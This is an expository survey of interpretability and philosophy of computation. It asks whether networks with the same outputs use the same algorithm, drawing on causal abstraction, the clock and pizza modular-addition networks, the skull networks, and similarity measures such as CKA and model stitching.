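Vafa and colleagues acknowledge a further limit of their method: someone has to propose the world model. A low score counts against that proposal but doesn't show what the network relies on instead. For Othello, they tested whether networks treat two boards as alike if the same moves are legal on both. All five pretrained networks distinguished such boards less well than boards with different legal moves (0.458 against 0.625 for the transformer). The original training task required legal moves, so this is plausibly part of what the networks rely on, but the researchers found it only because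 they thought to test for it.

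## Same function or same algorithm: two ways to say what a network computes

Anyone who asks what a network relies on assumes that what it computes involves more than its outputs. Two networks compute the same thing on a domain by the criterion of *extension* if they give the same output for every input in that domain. The criterion of *algorithm* also requires them to reach their outputs in the same way. The equal-count network and the lookup-table network classify all 16 strings of four brackets the same way, so they meet the first criterion. They don't meet the second, because one adds up the brackets and the other compares the string with six stored ones.

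The vision scientist David Marr made a similar distinction in *Vision* (1982), which describes information-processing systems at three levels. The top level is what a system computes and why, the middle level is its representations and algorithm, and the bottom level is its hardware. A cash register, for instance, adds. It may represent numbers in decimal or binary, which changes the steps for carrying digits, and it may use gears or transistors for either representation.

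The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems *weakly equivalent* if they compute the same input-output function, and *strongly equivalent* if they also use the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations. He couldn't observe people's algorithms directly, so he looked for indirect evidence, such as how much longer people take on harder cases. A simple feedforward network provides no such timing evidence because it runs through the same layers for every input, but researchers can read and change everything inside it.

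### Quus and the choice of domain

Extension is the simpler criterion, but it requires specifying which input-output pairs count. In a 1982 book on Wittgenstein, Saul Kripke defined *quus* as the function that gives x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. Suppose a woman who has only ever added numbers below 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A skeptic suggests that she has always meant quus by "plus", so the answer consistent with her past use is 5. All her earlier answers fit both functions. What she would have said about larger numbers doesn't settle the matter either. She would make mistakes on long sums and would not live to finish the longest, so her dispositions don't cover the infinitely many pairs of numbers that addition does.

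A network's weights fix an output for every input it can accept, but a version of the puzzle remains. For example, a network that adds three whole numbers in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, a common number format, outputs 16,777,216 for 16,777,216 + 1 + 0, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. We can describe the same outputs by saying that the network computes addition with rounding errors, or that it computes, without any errors, a function that differs from addition for large numbers.

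Stating a domain avoids the dispute over which departures from addition are errors. The network computes addition for non-negative whole numbers whose sum is at most 16,777,216. But choosing a domain is itself an idealization, because it leaves out inputs that the network accepts and answers. Someone who says that a network translates French is thinking of French sentences, not random letters, and nothing in the network marks where that domain ends.

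### Block's lookup-table machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argued that producing the right outputs is not enough for intelligence. He imagined a machine that stores every possible hour-long typed conversation with a judge in which the machine's half sounds like a sensible person. Whenever the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and gives the next line. It would pass for a person by only looking up its replies.

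Nobody could build this machine, because even if each of 10,000 characters left only two sensible options, it would have to store about 10³⁰¹⁰ conversations, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block's argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle. He concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls *psychologism*, but he doesn't claim that only one kind of processing could produce intelligent behavior.

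Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but thinks its linguistic behavior already shows this. He compares it to a man who woos someone with poetry that a friend whispers to him. On this view, "behavior" includes where the words came from, so the reply doesn't show that input-output pairs are enough. A defender of extension can more easily answer that Block's machine computes the same function as a person would on hour-long conversations, and that intelligence is a different question. The machine may also seem to lack something partly because it goes silent once the hour is up. The lookup-table network for brackets is similarly limited to the strings it was built for.

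### When are two algorithms the same?

To judge whether two networks use the same algorithm, we need an account of when two algorithms are the same. The logician Richard Shore asked for a precise definition that would group together all programs expressing the same algorithm. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no such definition exists.

Their first example is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The usual version divides the larger number by the smaller, keeps the smaller number and the remainder, and repeats until the remainder is 0. For 48 and 18, the remainders are 12, 6 and 0, and the answer is 6. Euclid's own version subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal. For 1,000 and 1, the division version needs one division and the subtraction version needs 999 subtractions. A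 third version replaces the remainder with the distance to the nearest multiple, which takes 48 and 18 to 6 in one step, because 48 is 6 away from 54. People call all three the Euclidean algorithm. Whether the first two are different programs can depend on the machine. A Turing machine that writes numbers as rows of strokes would most naturally divide by repeated subtraction, which makes the two programs the same.

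Whether two programs count as the same algorithm also depends on the purpose. If they differ only in memory use, they may count as one algorithm on a large computer but as two on a phone. A mathematician who borrows the idea for a proof may not care about memory at all.

Even for one person with one purpose, being the same algorithm may fail to be transitive, like being equivalent within a tolerance. Quicksort sorts a list by picking one element, the pivot, and separating the smaller elements from the larger ones. Some versions use the median of three elements as the pivot, and using the median of five instead hardly seems to make a new algorithm. But a series of such changes ends with the median of the whole list, and finding that is practically as hard as sorting.

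*Galois Theory of Algorithms* (2010) takes the opposing view and places algorithms between programs and functions. It lists changes to a program that leave the algorithm the same, such as doing two unrelated steps in the opposite order, or in two loops instead of one. Blass and colleagues grant that an earlier list of this kind has pleasant mathematical properties for a restricted class of programs. But its author did not claim that it captured the ordinary notion of an algorithm.

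For networks, the finest description lists every weight. At that level of detail, even a rescaled copy of the equal-count network follows a different algorithm from the original, and two training runs would almost never match. The coarsest description leaves out all intermediate steps and gives only the network's answer for each string. Any two networks with the same function then have the same algorithm, so the two criteria are equivalent. Useful claims rely on descriptions between these extremes, as when researchers sort networks that add numbers around a clock face into "clocks" and "pizzas".

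### Interchange interventions

In practice, researchers choose the level of detail by writing down a candidate algorithm and testing whether parts of the network behave like the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network if each variable corresponds to some part of the network, and setting that part's value changes the output as setting the variable would. The main test is the *interchange intervention*, in which the researcher runs the network on one input, replaces an internal value with the one that a second input produced, and completes the run.

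*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains this with the sum of three numbers. Two hand-built networks can show what the test adds to comparing outputs. Both take three digits x, y and z from 0 to 9 and output x + y + z, so they agree on all 1,000 inputs. Each has two middle units, which hold x + y and z in the *left-first* network, and x and y + z in the *right-first* network.

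The hypothesis is that a network first adds x and y. If the algorithm runs on (1, 2, 3) but uses the partial sum from (4, 5, 6), it gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. In the left-first network, replacing the first middle unit's value with its value on (4, 5, 6) gives 9 + 3 = 12, as the hypothesis predicts. The same swap in the right-first network gives 4 + 5 = 9, so its first middle unit does not hold x + y.

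However, a single swap can match by coincidence. Swapping the *second* unit of the right-first network gives 1 + 11 = 12, the same as the algorithm. But if the second input is (4, 5, 0), the algorithm still gives 12, while this swap gives 1 + 5 = 6. Geiger and colleagues therefore require a match for every pair of inputs, of which there are a million here, and require the same test for the variable that holds z.

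When researchers can't test every pair, they report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Over all million pairs, the hypothesis has an accuracy of 100% for the first unit of the left-first network, but only 10% for the first unit and 6.7% for the second unit of the right-first network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses this accuracy to measure how nearly an algorithm fits a network, and Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, describes it as a graded measure of faithfulness. Because the accuracy is an average over a chosen set of inputs, the algorithm criterion needs a stated domain, just as extension does.

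Trained networks rarely give such clean scores. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) tested GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sums of three numbers from 1 to 10. For each of the three possible pairs, the hypothesis that the model adds that pair first had intermediate accuracy across layers 5 to 11. The paper takes this as a sign that the network moves gradually from representing the separate numbers to representing their sum. If so, the question of which pair it adds first may have no answer.

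### Can every network implement every algorithm?

Single units in trained networks rarely hold a variable as neatly as in the two adding networks, so researchers often recode a layer before they look for variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, build this into their definition of implementation, under which a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the system after some invertible recoding of its internal state. They cite a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects are both matching or both mismatched. The natural algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. No groups of single units in the network corresponded to these steps, but rotating the space of a layer's activations was enough to reveal them.

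Recoding also makes the test easier to pass. Take a third network whose middle units copy x, y and z, and whose output unit adds them. Recode the middle layer as (x + y, y, z). Swapping the first recoded value from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3) gives 9 + 3 = 12, which matches the hypothesis "first add x and y", and the match holds for all million pairs. Recoding the layer as (x, y + z, z) gives a perfect match for "first add y and z", and a third recoding does the same for "first add x and z". By the definition, the network therefore implements three different algorithms, even though it does all its adding in one step.

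Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) raised a more extreme form of this problem. They argued that if implementing a program requires only some mapping from physical states to the program's states, almost any object implements almost any program. David Chalmers replied that the object's parts must also stand in the right causal relations. Causal abstraction makes that requirement precise, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for it. If recodings can be arbitrarily complicated, a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task that fits into its layers.

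The proof assumes, among other things, that no layer loses information about the input. It therefore doesn't apply to the left-first network, whose middle layer holds the values 3 and 3 for both (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3). No recoding of that layer can recover y + z, which is 5 for the first input and 4 for the second. Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer language model with random weights, as at the start of training, almost surely meets this assumption if one ignores rounding.

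They also trained flexible recodings on language models that had to complete a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. The candidate algorithm had one variable, which recorded the order in which two names appeared. Models with random weights, which cannot do the task, reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. A random network's activations still encode the sentence, so a flexible recoding can perform the computation that the network doesn't. Linear recodings distinguished trained models from random ones much better. In a model with 410 million parameters, they came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained.

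Rival algorithms can fit the same network even without flexible recodings. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two middle layers of three units to compute exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to map one or the other onto the network with perfect accuracy, with at least one mapping for each algorithm. Mappings of the same algorithm to different places count as separate explanations, and it is hard to tell candidates apart on a task with only four basic inputs. Networks trained on several such tasks at once had fewer perfect mappings, but the number stopped falling after four tasks.

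One response is to permit only linear recodings. That excludes the strangest mappings, but it assumes that networks store their variables linearly, and some small recurrent networks do not. The copying network would also still count as implementing all three algorithms, because each of those recodings is linear. Geiger, Harding and Icard keep the permissive definition because a successful recoding lets someone control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they think a good explanation should also help predict what the system will do in new cases, so not every true claim of implementation is a good explanation. Suppose a child can match pairs of shapes and faces. If she has learned a general algorithm for "same" and "different", she should also be able to match arrows that point up or down, provided she can tell the two directions apart.

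### What each criterion is good for

The best argument for extension is that whether two networks agree has a definite answer once we fix the domain and what counts as the output. The answer does not depend on how finely we describe the networks or which recoding we choose. That makes extension the right criterion for replacing one network with another. A company that replaces its bracket checker with a smaller one loses no accuracy if both give the same output on every string they will receive.

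The algorithm matters once the networks change, even if they agreed on every possible input before. Suppose the first middle unit fails and always gives 0. The left-first network then outputs z, and the right-first network outputs y + z. Fine-tuning also changes a network's weights, so networks with the same outputs may respond differently to the same further training.

A network's internals can also be evidence about how it behaves on untested inputs. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, compare this to learning chess by watching people play. The rules don't depend on whether a pawn is plastic, wood or a coconut, but a spectator who doesn't know the rules can guess from the matching shapes in the front row that those pieces all move alike. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution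 Behaviors*, similarly use a language model's internal variables to predict whether its answers to unfamiliar inputs will be correct.

Only some choices between algorithms affect such predictions. The three algorithms that fit the copying network give the same sum for any three numbers, so one can predict the network's next answer without choosing among them. Equal count and nested give different answers for `())(`, so choosing between them does affect predictions for a network trained on the other 12 strings.

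## Networks with the same outputs and different internals

Some comparisons of networks with the same outputs use a domain that contains every input the networks can receive. A difference in mechanism then matters only when someone changes the networks. Other comparisons use a domain that leaves out some inputs, and the different mechanisms may produce different outputs on those inputs.

### The clock and the pizza

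Modular addition wraps around, as on a clock face, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add pairs of numbers from 0 to 58 this way, with 59 counting as 0. The networks accept no other inputs, so researchers can check all 59 × 59 = 3,481 pairs. Zhong and colleagues compared two networks that both reach 100% accuracy and concluded that the two use different algorithms.

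Both networks start by placing each number a on a circle, at the point

(cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/59.

The whole number k sets how many places apart consecutive numbers lie. With k = 1 they are next to each other, and with k = 17 each number is 17 places further round than the last.

The *clock* algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had described earlier, adds the two angles. It has only the coordinates to work with, so it multiplies them:

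cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb.

It then compares the resulting point with the point for each possible answer c. This gives c the score

clock score = cos w(a + b − c),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The transformer's attention mechanism, which normally decides how much each input contributes, can perform the multiplication.

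The *pizza* algorithm doesn't multiply the inputs. It averages the two points, and their midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) · ( cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2) ).

The part in the outer brackets gives a direction that depends only on the sum, so all pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the center. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 12 and 2, 11 and 3, and 8 and 6 all add up to 2, and their midpoints all lie on the line from 1 o'clock to 7 o'clock. The points closest to each line form two opposite slices of the disc, like slices of pizza. To treat opposite slices alike, the network takes absolute values, which relu units can compute because |z| = relu(z) + relu(−z). The resulting score is approximately

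pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c).

The extra factor doesn't depend on c, so it shrinks the scores of all 59 answers equally and leaves the top answer unchanged, but the scores themselves differ. With k = 1, the clock gives the right answer a score of 1 for every pair, while the pizza gives it 1 when a and b are equal but only about 0.03 when they are 29 apart. Numbers that far apart are nearly opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is close to the center, where all the slices meet and a little noise can change the answer. Using several circles with different k reduces this problem, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The clock and pizza networks are therefore equivalent on all 3,481 pairs if the output is the top answer, but not if it is the list of scores.

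### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues used two measures to distinguish the algorithms. *Gradient symmetricity* compares how a score changes when the first number's point moves slightly with how it changes when the second's does. It is the average cosine similarity between these two gradients, and equals 1 if they always point the same way. The pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the two points, so moving either has the same effect. In the clock algorithm, the effect of moving one point depends on where the other is. This test covers a wider domain than the 3,481 pairs, since a slightly moved point no longer represents any number.

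*Distance irrelevance* uses only the scores of the right answers. It is the standard deviation of these scores among pairs with the same difference a − b, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. The pizza formula gives the same score to every pair with the same difference, so its distance irrelevance should be close to 0, while a clock network's should be closer to 1.

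| Measure | Pizza network | Clock network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

For the last row, Zhong and colleagues reduced each network's representation of the numbers to its three main circles. With a single circle, the pizza network's accuracy dropped to 32.8%, and its errors clustered at particular differences between a and b, as the formula predicts. Two networks that gave the same 3,481 answers thus behaved differently when their representations were reduced in the same way.

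The pizza network had constant attention, and the clock network had ordinary attention. When Zhong and colleagues blended the two designs, networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock as the share of ordinary attention rose, and wider networks switched at a higher share. Some networks were neither clocks nor pizzas. Only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, and some of the others arranged them along a line or a three-dimensional curve.

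### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, reply that both networks carry out the same, more abstract algorithm, the *approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem*. The exact theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 3, 10, 17 and so on leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, while 10, 23, 36 and so on leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The only number below 91 in both lists is 10. This works because 91 is 7 × 13. The number 59 is prime, so it can't be split up in this way, but each circle in a network does something similar by giving high scores to a group of answers close to the right one on that circle. The groups differ from circle to circle, and only the right answer gets the highest score on all of them.

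McCracken and colleagues prove that a few circles are enough. Suppose a network adds up the clock scores from m circles with randomly chosen values of k, and there are n possible answers. The right answer then beats every other by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For n = 59, a margin of a tenth of the highest possible score (δ = 0.1) and a probability of 95%, six circles are enough. For n = 590, eight would be enough. In experiments with clock, pizza and simpler networks, the number of circles grew roughly with the logarithm of n. When n was 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to use circles on which exact remainders work.

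This reply is compatible with the claim that the networks differ. McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract algorithm to a search procedure that one programmer implements with a linked list and another with a queue, and they accept that clock and pizza circuits may be very different in detail. So the networks share an algorithm at one level of description and have different ones at a finer level, like the versions of Euclid's method. The abstract algorithm is enough to predict how many circles a network needs, but predicting which sums a network will get wrong after losing some of its circles requires the pizza formula.

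A second paper from the same group disputes the finer description too. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the values entering the first layer of relu units in a clock network and a pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues. In both networks, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation for a single circle, and the values formed a filled disc, the shape that averaging two points produces. Adding angles would have put the values on the edge of a circle. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also prove that this edge pattern almost surely can't arise if the units' responses to the two inputs have the same statistical distribution, and they report that trained networks overwhelmingly meet this condition.

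If they are right, the network used as an example of the clock doesn't add angles the way Zhong and colleagues described. The two networks still aren't copies of each other, because their scores and gradients differed widely in the earlier tests, but those differences would need another explanation.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position as input and outputs that pixel's color, so the picture shows the network's output for every input in the domain.

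Visitors to a website called Picbreeder bred the first network. The site showed a visitor 15 pictures, each from a different network, and the visitor chose one or more as parents of the next generation. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the resulting network, which draws a skull, into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then took a second network with the same layers but random weights and trained it by gradient descent to output the same colors. The two networks' pictures are practically identical.

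Each internal unit's values across all pixels also form a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and different units correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the units' pictures are irregular patchworks, and the two halves of the skull match only in the output.

Kumar and colleagues also changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the bred network, changing one weight opens and closes the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, such changes distort the skull without any recognizable pattern. This *weight perturbation* shows what functions a network could reach through a small change, which can't be determined from its original outputs.

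Kumar and colleagues call a representation *fractured* if the network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, in several separate pieces. They call it *entangled* if things that should be independent affect each other. A representation without these faults is *unified* and *factored*. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) uses the function |x| as a simple example. The three formulas below all compute |x| for every real number, but changing one weight by 10% affects them differently.

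| Formula for \|x\| | Change | Result for negative x | Result for positive x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 · (relu(x) + relu(−x)) | 1 becomes 1.1 | 1.1 · \|x\| | 1.1 · \|x\| |
| 1 · relu(x) + 1 · relu(−x) | the first 1 becomes 1.1 | \|x\| | 1.1 · \|x\| |
| 2 · relu(x) − 1 · x | 1 becomes 1.1 | 1.1 · \|x\| | 0.9 · \|x\| |

The first formula uses a single weight for the slope on both sides, so the function stays symmetric when that weight changes. The second is fractured because it stores the slope twice. The third is entangled because changing one weight makes the left side steeper and the right side flatter. Even the first formula would lose its symmetry if a weight inside relu(x) changed, so a fair comparison has to cover many weights. Kumar and colleagues picked examples they considered representative and published the results for all the others.

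Lehman and Stanley, who also worked on the skull study, found that such differences affect later training. They repeatedly fine-tuned networks that compute |x| to a new slope and back, using only non-negative inputs, and then measured the error on negative inputs. Networks they had built by hand with a unified representation stayed much more accurate on negative inputs than networks trained from scratch. Experiments with images gave a similar result. However, asymmetric data, or a new slope too far from the old one, can break a unified representation.

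A unified representation doesn't determine what a network does outside the domain either. Lehman and Stanley point out that between −1 and 1, |x| coincides with a triangle wave, a zigzag that repeats forever. At x = 2, |x| is 2 and the triangle wave is 0. Both rules are tidy, so having tidy internals would not by itself favor one over the other.

### From the skull to large models

Kumar and colleagues tested whether the features of the trained skull network might be orderly in combinations of units, if not in single ones. They tried such combinations, and also changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disordered, and the bred one still varied in meaningful ways.

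A more serious limitation is that the bred network is unusual. People chose its ancestors for their looks, and symmetry appeared in that lineage long before the skull did. The comparison shows that a better organized network for this picture exists, but not how often ordinary training would find one. Kumar and colleagues don't blame gradient descent itself, and they cite earlier work in which the same kind of evolution, when given a Picbreeder picture as a fixed target, produced larger networks than people had bred.

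Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models are fractured too. When they asked GPT-3 for the total of 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, it was right in all three trials, but with 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese it was wrong in all three. They conclude that it used different procedures for the two kinds of object. The answers aren't enough to establish this, because a single adding procedure that sometimes received the wrong numbers could make the same errors. GPT-4 didn't make this mistake, but Kumar and colleagues say they can't tell whether it had a unified procedure or just better coverage of such questions.

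The skull network also learned only one picture, whereas a language model sees many examples of addition, which may push it toward using one procedure for all of them. Kumar and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest testing it by training networks on two, four or many more skulls. The skull network shows that a network can have perfect outputs and disordered internals, but it is still only a hypothesis that large models are like this.

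### When a different mechanism is a different function

The domain in the previous examples was complete, but a domain of photographs never is. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* describes an experiment with CIFAR-10 photographs in which the position of an added box of 3 by 3 pixels indicates the object's class. The researchers trained one network on photographs with the box and another on photographs without it. Both can classify photographs in which the box's position matches the class. When the researchers moved the box to random positions, the network trained without it did as well as before, but the network trained with it did much worse. The two networks had different mechanisms and also computed different functions, but the difference in function wasn't visible on photographs with a correctly placed box.

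Under the paper's definition, two networks are *mechanistically similar* if the same changes to the input, such as a new background, leave their loss unchanged. This definition concerns only outputs, so two networks with the same outputs for every possible input would count as similar whatever their internals. It suits a question about unfamiliar photographs, but it could not distinguish the three formulas for |x|.

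In a second experiment, the researchers trained networks on data in which 60% of the photographs had the box, then fine-tuned them on 2,500 photographs without the box. They compared ordinary fine-tuning at a low learning rate with their own method. The table shows average accuracy over three seeds.

| Test photographs | Ordinary fine-tuning | New method |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.8% | 74.1% |
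| Box in the right place | 98.7% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random place | 17.5% | 73.4% |
| Box kept, photograph replaced at random | 90.1% | 8.75% |

In the last row, a high figure means that the network relies on the box and ignores the photograph. The two kinds of network would score about the same on photographs without the box. With the box in a random place, their accuracies differ by almost 56 points, so on average they must disagree on at least that share of the photographs. Fine-tuning on clean photographs had barely reduced the reliance on the box.

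If the loss rises along the straight line between two networks' weights, there is a *barrier* between them. The researchers conjecture that if a barrier remains even after reordering the units, the two networks must have different mechanisms. They prove this for a simplified network with one hidden layer and support it with experiments on larger ones. Their new method therefore pushes the weights away from the original network's until a barrier separates the two, while training the network to represent photographs with and without the box in similar ways. However, some networks with different mechanisms have no barrier between them. The paper also cites Juneja and colleagues' finding that language models without a low-loss straight path between them generalized differently on McCoy and colleagues' sentence tests.

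### How many explanations fit one network?

The usual tests may accept thousands of mechanisms for a single network, although the comparisons so far assume that each network has only one. Méloux and colleagues found 159 ways to map two candidate algorithms onto a small network for exclusive or. They also searched in the opposite direction, starting with parts of the network. They found 85 parts, called *circuits*, that still gave every right answer when the rest of the network was deleted. For each circuit, they looked for ways to label its units with logical operations, such as "and" and "or", that were consistent with the units' values. They found an average of 535.8 labelings per circuit, or about 45,500 in all.

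They repeated both searches on networks of different sizes. As each of the two middle layers grew from two units to five, the median number of labeled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one labeled circuit. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

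The explanations conflict less than these totals suggest. For one circuit, Méloux and colleagues list 24 labelings. Two of them differ only at the output unit, which receives two values, P and Q. In one labeling the output is true when P is false, and in the other it is true when P is false and Q is true. These rules give different outputs only when P and Q are both false, which never happens on any of the four possible inputs. An interchange intervention can make both false by taking P from one run and Q from another, so it could distinguish the two labelings. But such interventions would still leave more than one explanation, because all 159 mappings had already passed them.

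One response is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts what a network will do and helps people control it. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that use different terms but make the same predictions. The comparison holds for explanations that agree on every input, but the XOR circuits had to match the network only on the four combinations of 0 and 1, sometimes with a little noise, and could behave differently elsewhere. Méloux and colleagues also consider stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. In their experiments, preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate.

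Later work addresses the objection that these networks are too small to be informative. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examines groups of neurons in pretrained language models from three families and tests every subset of each group. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) starts from Méloux and colleagues' result and finds that the different circuits produced by reasonable methods of analysis can't replace one another. These circuits must therefore behave differently under some input or intervention, so further tests could in principle rule some out.

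## Whether similar internal representations mean similar behavior

Working out a network's mechanism is slow, and several explanations may pass the usual tests. A quicker way to compare two networks internally is to run both on the same inputs and measure how similar their activations are, without explaining what the activations do. If a high similarity score meant that the networks behave alike, researchers could use such scores to find differences that a test set misses.

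### Comparing two hidden layers

To compare the internal representations of two networks, a researcher gives both networks the same inputs and chooses one layer from each. The researcher records each layer's activations in a table with a row for each input and a column for each unit. The rows of the two tables correspond to the same inputs, but the number of columns can differ.

Some differences between the tables are unimportant, such as the order of the units, so every similarity measure ignores certain changes. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists which changes each measure ignores. Measures based on canonical correlation ignore every invertible linear transformation of a layer, since the next layer's weights could undo it. One objection to these measures is that they count all full-rank layers as equivalent when the layers have more units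 than there are inputs.

*Linear centered kernel alignment* (CKA), a standard measure since 2019, ignores less. Subtract from each column its average, and call the resulting tables X and Y. In the form used by Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. Each entry of YᵀX measures how strongly a unit in one network varies together with a unit in the other. CKA is 0 if no unit in one layer is correlated with any unit in the other. It is 1 if the layers match after a rotation or reflection, a common rescaling and the addition of constants. The formula leaves out the *readout*, meaning the later layers that turn these activations into an output.

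### Two counterexamples

Two networks can have identical hidden layers and different outputs. Suppose both hidden layers copy the inputs x₁ and x₂, but one network outputs the sign of x₁ and the other the sign of x₂. On the four inputs (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), the CKA between the hidden layers is 1, but the networks disagree on the second and third inputs.

Two networks can also have identical outputs and very different hidden layers. Let y, u and v be independent variables with mean 0 and variance 1. One network's hidden layer is (y, 10u), the other's is (y, 10v), and both networks output the sign of y, so they never disagree. To find CKA, divide each product by the number of inputs, which cancels in the formula. XᵀX and YᵀY then both become a table with 1 and 100 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, whose norm is √(1² + 100²) = √10,001. The only value the layers share is y,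 so YᵀX has a single nonzero entry, 1. CKA is therefore

1² / (√10,001 · √10,001) = 1/10,001.

If the factor is c instead of 10, CKA is 1/(1 + c⁴), which is 1/2 when c is 1 and 1/17 when c is 2. CKA depends mainly on the directions in which activations vary most, whether or not the output depends on them. The table adds two more pairs, in which z, a and b are additional independent variables of the same kind, each as likely to be positive as negative.

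| Hidden layers | Outputs | CKA | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁, x₂) and (x₁, x₂) | signs of x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 50% |
| (y, 10u) and (y, 10v) | sign of y in both | 0.0001 | 0% |
| (y, 10u) and (z, 10u) | signs of y and z | 0.9999 | 50% |
| (10a, b) and (a, 10b) | sign of a + b in both | 0.02 | 0% |

In the third pair, the layers share only a variable that neither network uses. In the fourth, the layers contain the same information and both networks use all of it, but the layers stretch it in different directions.

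### Model stitching

*Model stitching* tests whether one network can use another's activations. A researcher takes the early layers of the first network and the later layers of the second, freezes both, and trains a small layer between them to convert the first network's activations into inputs for the second. If the combined network is about as accurate as the second one, the first network's activations contain the information that the second network's later layers use.

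Stitching handles the second counterexample better than CKA does, because a translation layer only has to pass on y, but it doesn't settle the first. If the layer copies x₁ and x₂ unchanged, the stitched network matches the second network perfectly, although the two original networks disagree half the time. If the layer swaps x₁ and x₂, the second network's readout gives the first network's answers. Successful stitching shows that the information is available in a usable form, but not that the first network uses it in the same way as the second.

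The result of a stitching test can also depend on its direction. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) gives the example of two successive layers of one network. The network already maps the earlier layer to the later one, but mapping back may fail because the later layer has lost information. Almudévar and Ortega therefore stitch in both directions, divide the stitched network's accuracy each time by that of the network that supplied the readout, and keep the lower ratio. They compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 vision models and found that stitching often worked much better in one direction than the other.

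A flexible translation layer may do part of the task itself, much as a flexible recoding can find an algorithm in a random network. The layer must also be trained, so a poor result can mean that the training went badly.

### Do similarity scores track agreement?

The counterexamples show what is possible, but trained networks might still follow a more regular pattern. In 2021, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt proposed judging similarity measures by whether they track differences in networks' behavior, including their accuracy on shifted data. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) built a larger benchmark on this idea, with 24 measures and networks for images, text and graphs.

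Two of the benchmark's six tests use ten networks that differ only in random seed, which gives 45 pairs. A measure does well if the pairs it scores as less similar also differ more in accuracy, or in their individual outputs. The other four tests check whether a measure can distinguish networks that were trained differently, or layers at different depths.

No measure did best on every test, and the ranks that Klabunde and colleagues collected in their survey depend heavily on the test. Representation topology divergence, which compares how points in the two layers join into clusters, came first in the disagreement test in the paper that introduced it. It ranked 17th of 24 in the benchmark's disagreement test, but second at separating networks trained on correct labels from networks trained on random ones. *From Layers to Networks* (2026), which tests new measures on the same benchmark, also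 describes their performance as very task-dependent.

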